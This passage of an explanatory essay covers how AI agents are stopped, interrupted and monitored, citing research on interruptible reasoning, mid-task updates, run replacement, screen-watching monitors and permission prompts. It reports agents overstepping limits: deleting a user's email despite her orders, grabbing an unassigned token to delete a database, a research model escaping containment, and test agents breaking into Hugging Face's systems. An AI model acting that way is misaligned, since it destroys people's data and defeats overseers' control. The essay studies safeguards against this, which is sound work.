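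Thirty-five seconds would be slow for protecting files, since another 16,400 would be deleted in that time at the rate in the Claude Code case. Control Room also takes effect at the job's next request for output, so a command that is already running could presumably finish. But OpenAI built it to contain models under development, whose misbehaviour may last for hours. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) lists the halt among the research safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, along with training without internet access. OpenAI's public services have separate means of taking a model offline.

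Two months earlier, on 20 September, a research model found a gap in its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A working 35-second halt would have prevented nearly all of that delay, but it would not have shortened the 15 minutes before the alert, because the 35 seconds start only when a person or system decides to stop the run.

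### What each failure calls for

The two incidents needed different safeguards. The table shows what each would probably have done.

| Safeguard | Yue's inbox | PocketOS's database |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command that the harness enforces | Saved the email not yet deleted | Come too late |
| Permissions limited to the task | Prevented the deletion, with read-only access | Blocked the request, with a token for domains only |
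| Approval that the agent cannot give itself | Prevented the deletion | Blocked the request |
| Deletion that takes effect after a delay | Allowed Yue to restore the email | Given Crane time to cancel |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Allowed Yue to restore the email | Restored the data, as Railway's did after two days |

Narrow permissions are the most attractive of these because they work even if nobody notices an error. Crane wants services to limit a token by the kind of operation, the environment and the resource. With such a token, the agent could have changed a domain name but not deleted a volume. But the limit has to cover every credential the agent can reach. PocketOS's agent went looking for a token it had not been given for its task, and if that one had failed, it might have found another. Passwords and tokens should therefore not be stored in files that an agent can read.

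Permissions don't help when the task itself involves deleting. The developer then needs to require confirmation before the deletion, through a channel that only the person controls. One of Crane's suggestions is for the service to ask for the volume's name. That would slow down a person who clicked the wrong button, but an agent can type the name as easily as it typed the request. Approval by text message or email is better, provided the agent cannot read those messages. An agent like Yue's, with access to the user's email, could find the approval link and follow it.

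The gate should also be used rarely, because people may come to approve prompts by habit. Permanently deleting an email needs a gate, but archiving one doesn't because it is easy to reverse.

With delayed deletion, the service hides the data at once but erases it only after, say, seven days, which raises T from nine seconds to a week. Crane's ten minutes would have been fast enough. Many email services already do this with a trash folder, and the comment in Yue's case suggests that her agent was using one. The delay uses extra storage, and a company that has to erase personal data promptly needs a way to bypass it. An agent that can empty the trash can also bypass the delay, so someone else should hold the permission to erase immediately.

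Backups are the last resort because they don't depend on stopping anything. They protect the data only if a credential that can delete the data can't also delete the backups. At Railway, the same credential could delete the data and the ordinary backups, but not the off-site ones.

The outside service can also stop an agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. It could do this without access to the agents' harness because it controlled the systems they were attacking. Railway similarly controlled the volume it was asked to delete, but it had no rule that would have delayed the deletion.

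### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and that the system then come to a halt in a safe state. The Act classes systems as high-risk mostly because of what people use them for, so this requirement may not cover a personal email assistant or a programming agent.

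A stop button would meet this requirement but would not have helped PocketOS. Perez, a law professor, objects that such rules rarely specify who may stop a system, when, or what counts as a safe state. A half-cleared inbox is safe to leave as it is, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave customers with records in two places. Stopping work in one place can also leave other work running elsewhere, as with OpenClaw's background commands.

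A stop button also doesn't help if nobody presses it. Perez describes the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of a station escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and people passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Pressing that button takes no permission or expertise, whereas stopping an agent usually takes both. The person must also recognise from a stream of commands that something is wrong.

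To find out how often people stop harmful AI systems, Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 reported incidents under a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, the system was not stopped. That figure doesn't measure how often stop orders fail, because in some incidents nobody may have tried to stop the system, and in others, such as when a chatbot had already made a false statement, there may have been nothing left to stop. Agents halted before they do harm are also unlikely to appear in a collection of harmful incidents, which would make stops look rarer than they are.

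Where a stop had been possible, Perez found that what was missing for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to order a stop, while for agents and physical harms it was mostly the technical means. Yue's case only partly fits this pattern. She had the right to stop her own agent, and OpenClaw had a stop command that she could have sent from her phone, but the harness did not recognise the orders she wrote as stop commands.

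Perez also examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to be able to stop a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at every place where someone could halt an agent, along with safeguards for when a stop fails. PocketOS recovered its data through one such safeguard.

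## Models and agents given new instructions in the middle of a task

Summer Yue's orders to stop may have waited in a queue while her agent deleted email. Even if they had reached the model at once, it would have had to drop its plan, work out which of its earlier conclusions no longer held, and continue from the right place. Researchers have tested how well models do this both during a chain of reasoning and during a task on a website.

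### Interrupting a model's reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which can take minutes. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, first let a model finish a maths or programming problem and measured the length of its reasoning. They then cut the same reasoning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that length, intervened, and let the model continue. They intervened in three ways:

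- a hard interrupt ends the reasoning and makes the model answer at once;
- a soft interrupt asks the model to hurry but lets it go on reasoning;
- an update changes the problem, for example by correcting a number.

Wu and colleagues ran their main tests on three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, because anyone who runs an open model can edit its reasoning midway. They also tested GPT-OSS-120B, Nemotron-3-Nano and two small relatives of DeepSeek-R1. Closed models don't allow edits to their reasoning, so the researchers switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's own reasoning and had it reason in its answer instead. It showed the same failures as the open models, but this is weak evidence of how it reasons normally.

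Models generally answered more accurately the later a hard interrupt came. On harder problems, however, an early interrupt could make the final answer up to ten times as long as usual, because the model carried on reasoning inside the answer. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, the reasoning moved into the program's comments, one of which reads "So I'm stuck again." This leakage means that a user who wants an immediate answer has to wait, and that measuring only the reasoning section underestimates how much computation the model uses.

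Soft interrupts, which ask the model to hurry, did little harm on easy problems but cut accuracy by up to 30% on hard ones. The main cause was what the paper calls panic, in which the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it has left. GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of runs on competition maths when the request came 30% of the way through, and in 4.6% when it came at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often, in 52.8% of runs.

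In one run, GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of 210 possible lottery draws would win a prize. One of those would win the grand prize, so the correct answer was 1/115. After the request to hurry, it set up the right division but wrote 1/105, which was a slip in carrying out the calculation rather than a mistake in planning it.

Wu and colleagues wrote the request in the model's own voice, as a promise to "deliver the solution without delay", so a model that then answers immediately is arguably just continuing the text as written. This explanation is simpler than fear, which the word "panic" suggests.

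### Updates and self-doubt

To test updates, the researchers altered known problems so that the answer changed, then sent a correction that restored the original. In one altered programming problem, a jury could award scores from 0 to y, and the update changed the minimum to 1. After processing the update, the model returned to the earlier wording, detected the contradiction and kept switching between the two versions. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt and attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates to it, although GPT-OSS showed little of it. Late updates reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60%.

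The researchers added a short prompt that surrounded the update with sentences in the model's voice, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user". This removed the loss on the two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on competition maths and programming, where Qwen3 remained especially fragile. A paraphrase worked about as well, so the exact words don't seem to matter. With the prompt, taking in an update usually required less reasoning than starting again.

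The model had not verified anything, though. The sentence is true only if the harness adds it to messages that really come from the user. If the harness added it to text from a web page or an email, the model might follow a malicious instruction that it would otherwise have doubted.

Most harnesses do not write into the model's reasoning. OpenClaw, for example, adds a new message after a tool call finishes. Wu and colleagues came closer to this when they ended the reasoning and gave the update as an ordinary user message. This method worked slightly less well than the added prompt but better than inserting the update alone into the reasoning.

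### Changing an agent's task on a website

A maths problem leaves nothing behind when the user changes it, but an agent may already have filled in forms or changed records. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and the shop's management pages. Each task came in three versions:

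- in an addition, the user leaves out a necessary detail and supplies it later;
- in a revision, the user corrects a mistake in the request;
- in a retraction, the user drops a requirement.

The agent first carried out the original request to the end. The researchers then replayed the first 60% of its actions, gave the agent the update and let it continue. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, along with models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

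When the update was an addition, Opus completed about 50% of tasks within 10 actions of the update and 55% within 30. Sonnet went from 40% to 44% and Haiku from 33% to 38%. The other three models reached 23% to 30% after 30 actions. So an agent that hasn't adapted within about 10 actions is unlikely to do so later, and a monitor could use this as a signal to ask the user for help.

The table compares each updated run with a run of the same task in which the agent never got the update. It adds up the results for all six models, giving 990 pairs for each kind of update.

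| Kind of update | Succeeded only with the update | Succeeded both times | Succeeded only without the update | Failed both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 271 | 85 | 20 | 614 |
| Revision | 311 | 22 | 5 | 652 |
| Retraction | 181 | 158 | 45 | 606 |

The update could spoil only the 335 runs, out of 2,970, that succeeded without it. It apparently spoiled 70 of them, about a fifth. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because an agent can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on another. Sonnet's four spoiled runs with additions also took an average of 22 more actions than the matching runs without an update.

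Most pairs failed both times, but this doesn't show that interruptions caused the failures, because Zou and colleagues did not compare these agents with agents that had the complete request from the start. Many of the tasks might have been too hard for the agents even without interruptions. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The paper also varied when the update came and concludes that weaker models do worse with late updates. That conclusion is doubtful, because the figures in its table for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical at three of the four positions. Opus did no worse with late updates, completing 47% of tasks when the update came a fifth of the way through the run and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through.

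In one failed run, a user asked the agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, and the agent entered a starting point on the map site and requested a route. The user then added that the trip should start at Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. The agent acknowledged this but left the old starting point in the "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong trip. In a successful run, the agent changed the field and calculated the routes again. Adding the new instruction to the context was not enough, because the web page still contained the old starting point.

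### Replacing a run with a new version

If a plan has become useless, the harness can abandon the run and start another, but the ordinary servers that run models handle this poorly. After an abort, output from the old run can still be queued, and the server may have to finish a long computation before starting the new request. It may also discard work that the new run could have used.

*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes RETIRE, an NVIDIA system that gives each attempt at a task a version number. In the paper's example, a programming agent is changing an interface that other programs depend on when the user tells it to keep the interface and change only the code behind it. The old plan is now wrong, but the agent still needs the program files it has read. The harness decides to replace the run and supplies the new context, and the server then takes five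 steps.

1. It makes the new version current and rejects anything that carries the old number, including output already waiting in a queue.
2. It starts no more work for the old version and brings running work to a halt at the next safe point.
3. It finds the opening stretch of text that both contexts share, and checks that the stored computation for it is complete and that no old process can still alter it.
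4. It starts the new version from this stored computation, so it only has to process the text that differs.
5. It frees the old version's remaining memory in the background while the new version runs.

The server stops the old work before passing on the stored computation, because the old work could otherwise corrupt it. It doesn't wait to free all the old memory first, because that would delay the user for no benefit.

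In 18 tests of ordinary aborts, users' programs received a total of 170 obsolete tokens, the short pieces in which a model produces text. RETIRE let none through. In a separate test, the new run produced its first output after a median of 951 milliseconds with RETIRE, compared with 1,127 after an ordinary abort and restart. That difference hardly matters to a user, and it nearly disappeared when an ordinary server still had all the reusable computation in memory.

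The benefit was larger when interruptions came in bursts. Zhang and colleagues replayed the busiest two minutes from a month of recorded interruptions to programming agents. Over three trials, all nine final versions produced output with RETIRE, but only three did with ordinary aborts, because the server was still busy with abandoned work. The test was deliberately severe, but a worried user sending repeated corrections could create a similar burst.

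### Work already sent out

RETIRE controls what the model's server does and leaves actions in the outside world to the harness. Suppose an agent asks a mailing service to invite 200 customers to an event, and the service sends 10 emails a second. After five seconds, the user corrects a mistake in the date. The server rejects all further output from the old version almost immediately, but the mailing service already has the list and sends the wrong date to the remaining 150 customers over the next 15 seconds.

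To prevent this, the harness has to cancel the job at the mailing service as well. If the cancellation takes effect one second after the correction, 60 customers have the wrong date and 140 have received nothing. The new version of the run must then send a correction to the 60 and an ordinary invitation to the 140. It can only do this if the harness passes on the old version's report of which emails went out. That report is still true when it arrives late, so the harness should not reject every late message from the old version.

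### Options milder than a full stop

Users can make many corrections without abandoning the run. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that when an emergency stop causes a costly interruption and a slow restart, people avoid using it and work around the problem while the process runs. Herrmann offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible for agents too. A user who would lose an hour of an agent's work by pressing "stop" has a reason to let the agent continue after an odd-looking command and hope the command was harmless.

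Herrmann calls the alternative intervenability, which means that people can change what an automated system does for a limited time or a single case without shutting it down. In the chapter's example, a truck's automatic brake assistant may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it back on. A better control would suspend the assistant for a set time, then reactivate it and notify the driver.

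Automatic reactivation is sensible for a brake assistant because the assistant protects people, but automatically restoring an agent's permission to delete files would be dangerous. If a user suspends that permission because something looks wrong, a timer alone should not restore it.

Herrmann also sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they demand. With a self-parking car, the easiest is to pause it until a group of children has passed. Taking the wheel is harder, and changing the distance at which the car turns is harder still. The upper levels involve experimenting with settings, planning for a later period, or allowing for side effects on other systems. Herrmann derived the ranking from a theory of action, not from watching people. If the ranking is right, a frightened user can probably manage only the lowest levels, so pausing should take one click.

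Software can choose among more options than a person in a hurry. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six "interruption primitives" for a control system outside the model. The table applies them to an agent clearing out an inbox.

| Primitive | What the control system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a question is resolved | Hold the next deletion while a program checks the agent's permissions |
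| Escalate | Passes the decision to someone with more authority | Ask the owner of the inbox |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Allow reading and archiving only |
| Modify | Changes the action before it takes effect | Replace "delete" with "archive" |
| Defer | Allows the action once a condition holds, with a deadline | Delete after the backup has finished |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier state and reverses what it can | Restore messages from the trash |

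Pausing and deferring overlap, since both wait for a condition, but the list is useful because it separates interventions that need a person from those that don't. Narrowing is especially attractive when someone suspects an error but isn't sure, because the agent can continue the harmless part of its work and a false alarm disrupts little.

Tallam identifies seven points at which a control system could intervene, from forming a plan to recording what happened. The critical point is when a tool call leaves the system, because after that the system can only compensate for the call with a second action, such as cancelling a booking. For actions that can't be compensated for in this way, like sending an email, Tallam would require explicit permission in advance. Tallam measured only the decision-making component, so nobody has shown that the whole design works with a live agent.

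### How people resume a task

People often have trouble resuming a task even when nothing about it has changed. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain this with a theory in which goals compete in memory and the most active one directs behaviour. A goal's activation m depends on how many times n the person has retrieved it and how long T the person has had it:

m = ln(n / √T)

Suppose someone retrieves a goal 10 times in its first 4 seconds, which gives it an activation of ln(10/2), or about 1.6. If the person then doesn't think of the goal during a one-minute interruption, its activation falls to ln(10/8), or about 0.2. A new goal just retrieved 10 times in 4 seconds has an activation of about 1.6, so the person retrieves that one instead. The old goal needs a boost from a cue, such as a half-finished form on the screen, and the cue works only if the person connected it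 with the goal before the interruption.

Very short interruptions can make people lose their place. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven small tasks whose initials spelled "UNRAVEL". Now and then the students had to stop and type a few characters. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled how often they did the wrong step next, and interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled it. They did not make more errors within the steps, so the interruptions affected their memory of their place in the cycle rather than their attention in general.

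This effect may depend on the length of the sequence. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* used sequences of three or four steps and found that people resumed more slowly but made no more errors. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) found in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* that longer and more demanding interruptions also slow people down. In an experiment by Trafton (2003), people who had an eight-second warning resumed faster than people who had none, although those without a warning improved with practice.

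An agent doesn't need to rehearse its goal in this way. According to *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people keep their place by combining a fading memory of the last step they completed with knowledge of the order of the steps. A harness can store both exactly. If it saves the full context and the result of every tool call, the agent can resume after a week with the same record it had when it stopped. A warning could still be useful, mainly to let a tool call finish so that the agent doesn't leave a file half written.

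A disadvantage of a perfect record is that it also keeps outdated information. Altmann and Trafton argue that the fading of goals in memory helps people, because it makes them reconsider what they are doing instead of persisting with an old goal. Text in an agent's context doesn't fade. Unless compaction removes it, the old starting point remains word for word beside the new one, and the model has to work out each time which applies.

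The record also describes the situation as it was, which may since have changed. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people were slower to resume a puzzle if the visual cues had changed during the interruption. That delay can alert a person that something is different. An agent may continue without any delay and act on a page that no longer matches the user's request. After an update, the harness should therefore require the agent to recheck every form, file or pending job that depended on the old instruction before it acts again. This works when the user announces the change, but detecting an unannounced change requires a separate monitor.

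## A second program that watches the agent and cancels outdated actions

If a web page changes while an agent is deciding where to click, the agent won't detect the change until it next checks the page, and by then it may have clicked in the wrong place. A second program that watches the page could cancel the click in time. People have a similar built-in check that monitors a movement as it starts and can often stop it before it is complete.

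### How people catch their own errors

*Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) reviews experiments in which people press a button as fast as they can, for example with the right thumb for a blue signal and the left for a yellow one. Electrodes over the thumb muscles pick up activity too weak to press the button. On some trials the wrong thumb's muscle starts to contract, the contraction dies away, and the person presses the correct button. Researchers call this a partial error. An onlooker sees only a correct response, and people notice only about a third of their own partial errors.

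Partial errors make it possible to measure the monitoring separately from the errors:

correction ratio = partial errors / (partial errors + full errors)

In one study, children pressed the wrong button on 9.7% of trials and young adults on 3.5%, but both groups caught about three quarters of their wrong starts. The children monitored themselves as well as the adults did but made more wrong starts. Hurrying, however, weakens monitoring, and the share of wrong starts that people catch can fall from 93% when they aim for accuracy to 71% when they aim for speed. A high error rate in an AI agent could likewise come from a poor agent or a poor monitor.

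People also correct full errors quickly. In one experiment, the correcting press came 179 ms after the wrong one, while an ordinary correct response took 382 ms. The brain must therefore detect the error at about the moment it happens. Scalp recordings show a signal called the error negativity, which begins about 35 ms after the wrong muscle becomes active and before the button moves. It is largest for full errors, usually smaller for partial errors and smallest for correct responses. It also appeared in a patient who had lost the nerve fibres that carry touch and movement signals, so the brain can check a movement without that feedback.

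People respond more slowly after an error. The error seems to distract them at first, which can make the next response slower and less accurate. If the next signal comes later, they tend to be slower but more accurate, which is consistent with greater caution. Tiredness weakens these reactions. In one experiment, people corrected 73% of their errors when fresh but only 39% when tired. Offering the tired people money restored their speed but little of their monitoring.

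Catching an error doesn't help without a way to act on it. In August 1985 a French traffic controller sent a train onto a single-track line near Flaujac before the oncoming train had arrived. He realised his error almost at once but had no way to contact the driver, and 35 people died in the collision.

### What the error signal might measure

Norman and Shallice's supervisory system steps in when a habit is about to go wrong, but their theory does not explain how it detects the need. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, propose that the brain monitors conflict, which they define as the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. For two responses with activations a₁ and a₂ that inhibit each other with strength w, their measure comes to

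conflict = w × a₁ × a₂

If w is 1, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09, while two activations of 0.5 give 0.25. If only one response is active, the conflict is zero.

Botvinick and colleagues applied this measure to an existing computer model of a task in which people identify the middle letter of a row such as HHSHH. Random noise sometimes pushes the wrong response over its threshold before the model has finished processing the letters. Processing continues, so the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still active, and conflict peaks just after the error, much as the error negativity does. The model can detect this conflict without information about which response was correct. When the researchers let conflict adjust the control settings in related models, those models also became slower and more accurate after an error.

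An older account holds that the brain compares a copy of the command it sent to the muscles with the response it intended. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* objects that a similar signal follows correct responses, where there is no mismatch. Conflict between responses explains this more easily, because a correct response can also compete with another response. The question is still open, and *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* cites studies on both sides.

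Comparison is easier to build for an agent. A harness normally receives only the tool call the model outputs, so it has no competing call from which to calculate conflict. But it can store the model's input at the time of the call and compare that with the current situation.

### How NightWatch decides

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces NightWatch, a monitor of this kind for agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Such an agent usually takes a screenshot, reasons about it, acts, waits for a fixed time and takes another, so it can't see what happens between screenshots. NightWatch adds a small model with 0.8 billion parameters that watches the screen at ten frames a second, and leaves the agent's own model and instructions unchanged.

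The program first compares pixels to detect whether the screen has changed noticeably. The small model then answers questions from a fixed list of 16, such as whether a new dialog box has appeared or whether something is still loading. Nearly all are yes-or-no questions, and none refers to a particular application or task. The model only gives a probability for each answer. Ordinary code compares these probabilities with fixed thresholds and decides what to do.

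| Intervention | When it can happen | What triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | While the agent is reasoning | A probability of at least 0.5 that a new dialog, an error or a different page has appeared | Cancels the reasoning and restarts it from the current screen |
| Void | Just before an action | A probability of at least 0.8 that the target has gone, changed or become covered, or that a new dialog has appeared | Discards the action and makes the agent choose again |
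| Wake | After an action | No noticeable change for 0.3 seconds, a probability of at least 0.99 that the screen has settled, and less than 0.5 that it is loading | Gives the agent a new screenshot at once |

An advertisement or a ticking clock should not interrupt the agent, so the code ignores a change if the model assigns a probability of at least 0.6 to its being irrelevant. The system also allows at most two interruptions and two voided actions per step, because a page that never stopped changing could otherwise keep the agent from acting. If the small model doesn't confirm that the screen has settled, fallback rules wake the agent within ten seconds.

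In one test game, the agent had to click the swatch that matched a target colour. It chose the cyan swatch, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. Just before the click, NightWatch compared a close-up of the chosen spot in the old screenshot with the same spot on the current screen. It gave a probability of 0.97 that the original swatch was no longer there, so the code discarded the click, which would have landed on orange. The agent looked again and clicked the right swatch.

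This resembles a partial error, since the system stopped a wrong action after the agent had chosen it and before it took effect. But comparing the click with the agent's plan would not have revealed the error, because the click matched the plan. The rotating swatches had made the plan itself out of date.

### Results, false alarms and costs

Su and colleagues tested NightWatch on 100 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified and 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, whose web pages change while the agent works. They ran each task three times. The table shows the results for the larger of two agents, MiMo-V2.6-Flash.

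| Measure | Fixed waits | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks completed | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Total time per desktop task | 666 s | 615 s |
| Time per desktop task outside the agent's reasoning | 197 s | 133 s |
| Desktop actions taken after the screen had changed | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Cost of the agent's model per desktop task | 2.10 cents | 2.16 cents |
| Web tasks completed | 39.5% | 44.2% |

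The evidence that NightWatch saves time on the desktop is fairly convincing, and the smaller agent saved time too. The savings came mostly from waking the agent sooner. NightWatch canceled only 0.03 actions per desktop task, because most screen changes had nothing to do with the target.

The improvement on web tasks is less certain. With NightWatch, 65 of 147 runs succeeded instead of 58, and the smaller agent completed 34.7% of the web tasks with or without it. When the researchers rebuilt the fixed-wait method inside their own controller and ran it separately, it completed 33.3% of the tasks, about six percentage points below the original, so differences of this size can arise without a watcher.

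There is better evidence that voiding prevents outdated clicks. On the web tasks, the target had changed before 3.6% of targeted actions with the full system and before 15.9% with voiding switched off.

The paper measures false alarms most directly for waking the agent. In a validation test, the small model correctly identified 183 of 196 screens that had finished changing and wrongly classified the screen as settled at 1 of 201 moments when more changes were coming. At that rate, a run with 100 such moments would have about a 39% chance of at least one early wake. This is acceptable because waking early loses only a little time, but the same rate could be intolerable if a false alarm shut down a company's server.

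Su and colleagues do not report how many interruptions and voided actions were unnecessary. Together, the necessary and unnecessary ones discarded 2.5 seconds of reasoning per desktop task. The watcher also needs its own graphics processor, which the cost in the table does not include.

The agent did worse with a larger monitor, completing only 32.7% of the web tasks. That monitor used a model more than 30 times the size of NightWatch's and took 7.6 seconds per call, while NightWatch's model takes about a quarter of a second for the check before an action. In the race model, the time the monitor takes to run counts towards the time it takes to stop, so a more capable monitor can be less useful if it is slow.

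The second program also has to check for the right kind of change. PUSV, an earlier method, cancels a click if enough pixels have changed. With PUSV, the larger agent completed 33.3% of the web tasks, fewer than the agent with fixed waits, and it did especially badly on live dashboards. Dashboards refresh constantly without moving their buttons, and counting changed pixels can't distinguish these refreshes from changes that matter.

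Even a good watcher cannot make the agent faster. The agent failed 21 of the web tasks in every run, with or without NightWatch, often because the screen changed faster than the agent could respond. Checking the screen also doesn't detect a bad plan. The agent failed 11 desktop tasks every time too, and in most of those runs it ended the task itself with a wrong result.

### Detecting that an agent is in trouble

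A more advanced monitor would warn that an agent is struggling before it does anything clearly wrong. Something similar may be possible in people. Datta, Cusack and colleagues (2008), in *The P300 as a Marker of Waning Attention and Error Propensity*, had 25 people press a key for every digit except 3. The participants wrongly pressed it for 41% of the 3s, and one brain response to the digit just before these slips was weaker on average. That average comes from about a hundred slips per person, so it does not show that individual slips can be predicted.

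In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) tried to find such moments in recorded runs of a programming agent that was fixing bugs. A program called HEART estimated, from 0 to 1, how frustrated a human developer would be after the same events. One trigger called for a pause whenever frustration reached 0.7, and two others used confusion or a sum of negative emotions. In all five runs, frustration passed 0.7 between the 12th and 21st action and stayed above it to the end. The triggers fired on 39% to 83% of actions, which was too often to pick out a moment to intervene.

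Modgil first concluded that agents, unlike people, do not recover from frustration. The corrected version of the paper withdraws this explanation because of two faults in the method:

- The replay gave HEART a time of zero between actions, so frustration never faded as the design intended.
- None of the eight rules that converted the agent's actions into emotions could reduce frustration, so HEART could not have registered a recovery.

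The firing rates still stand, but they are evidence about the monitor and not about the agent.

In a second paper, Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, replayed 20 runs with the fading switched on and different times between actions. With one second or less, the alarm still stayed on almost constantly once it had started. With 60 seconds or more, it almost never went off. A simple calculation explains why. Frustration fades towards a resting level of 0.1 with a half-life of 150 seconds. It stays at the threshold only if the average amount r that each action adds is at least as large as the amount that fades in the Δt seconds between actions:

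r ≥ (1 − 2^(−Δt/150)) × (0.7 − 0.1)

The average action added between 0.015 and 0.036 to frustration. Modgil timed a small, fast agent at a median of 1.53 seconds per action, which lets only 0.004 fade, so frustration keeps building. If the agent takes 60 seconds per action, perhaps because it is waiting for a person's approval, 0.145 fades and the alarm doesn't go off. The rule is only approximate and predicted the right range for the switch in 8 of the 20 runs. But a developer who tested this monitor on a fast agent and then used it on a slow one might not notice that the alarm no longer goes off.

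The alarm went off only when frustration rose above 0.7, and it reset only once frustration fell below 0.5. It fired at most three times per run, which solves the problem of the constant alarm. However, this doesn't ensure that the alarm comes at the right time, and in the one run that people had labelled, it did not reproduce their choices.

People could not agree on the right time either. Three annotators with the same written instructions reviewed 56 actions of one run and marked where someone should make the agent pause, reflect or clarify. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. All three never flagged the same action, and exactly two flagged the same one only six times. Their agreement score was 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One annotator had first asked for clarification at 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions.

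AI judges with the same instructions did poorly as well. The small model gpt-5.4-mini never called for an intervention. In Modgil's main results, the larger models scored at most 0.22 on F1, which is 1 when a judge finds every labelled moment and raises no false alarms. Repeating one test with the same settings changed the number of alarms from 6 to 13. The F1 scores mean little, however, because they measure agreement with a single annotator whom the other two often contradicted.

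One labelled run and three annotators are too few to show that nobody can time interventions well. The agent in that run also eventually fixed the bug, so it may not have needed any intervention.

### Giving a monitor something to compare

A recording can show whether NightWatch's answers are right. To train the small model to recognise a settled screen, Su and colleagues checked whether the recorded screen changed again within the next second, without relying on anyone's opinion. A developer can check just as easily whether a swatch has moved. It is harder to check whether an agent should have stopped to reflect, so a developer can't easily find out how often a monitor that makes this judgement is wrong.

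Developers can sometimes replace a broad question with a narrower one. For example, one of Modgil's other triggers tests whether an agent is stuck by checking whether the agent has made the same tool call at least three times in five actions, with at least two errors. A program can check this reliably, though someone still has to decide whether the pattern justifies an interruption. Narrow checks miss problems that developers did not foresee, so a broad monitor may still be worth having where the possible harm is severe.

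The same approach can work without a screen. *Agents as Software* (2026) recommends that a monitor record where each fact came from, when the agent observed it and whether later events have made it doubtful. Suppose an agent reads an order for ten chairs at 10:02 and prepares an invoice, but the customer changes the order to eight at 10:04. If the harness has stored the version of the order that the agent read, it can compare that with the current version and hold the invoice. It couldn't detect the change from the invoice alone, because the amount would look normal.

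A person's brain holds both the command to the thumb and the intention behind it, so the check can begin within 35 ms and needs no outside record. An agent's harness gets no such signal with a tool call. The model may notice an error if it reads back the result, but only after the action. To catch the error earlier, a developer has to decide what the monitor should compare, store the earlier state, and put the monitor where it can still hold the action back. NightWatch can hold actions back because it sits between the agent and the mouse, whereas the controller at Flaujac knew about his error but could not reach the train.

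## Permission prompts in Claude Code: when approving becomes a habit

NightWatch uses a small model to check an agent's click before it takes effect. Other systems leave this check to the user through a permission prompt, in which the harness displays an action and waits for a yes or no before carrying it out. Claude Code originally required approval by default for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

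A prompt gives the user as much time as they need, so they don't have to race the agent as Yue did. But the user still has to read the command, and someone who has approved hundreds of harmless ones may press "yes" without reading the next. Approving has then become a habit, because the prompt triggers the key press whether or not the user would want the command to run.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

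Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and a later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful reader would approve those too, so neither figure proves that users are careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, though a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

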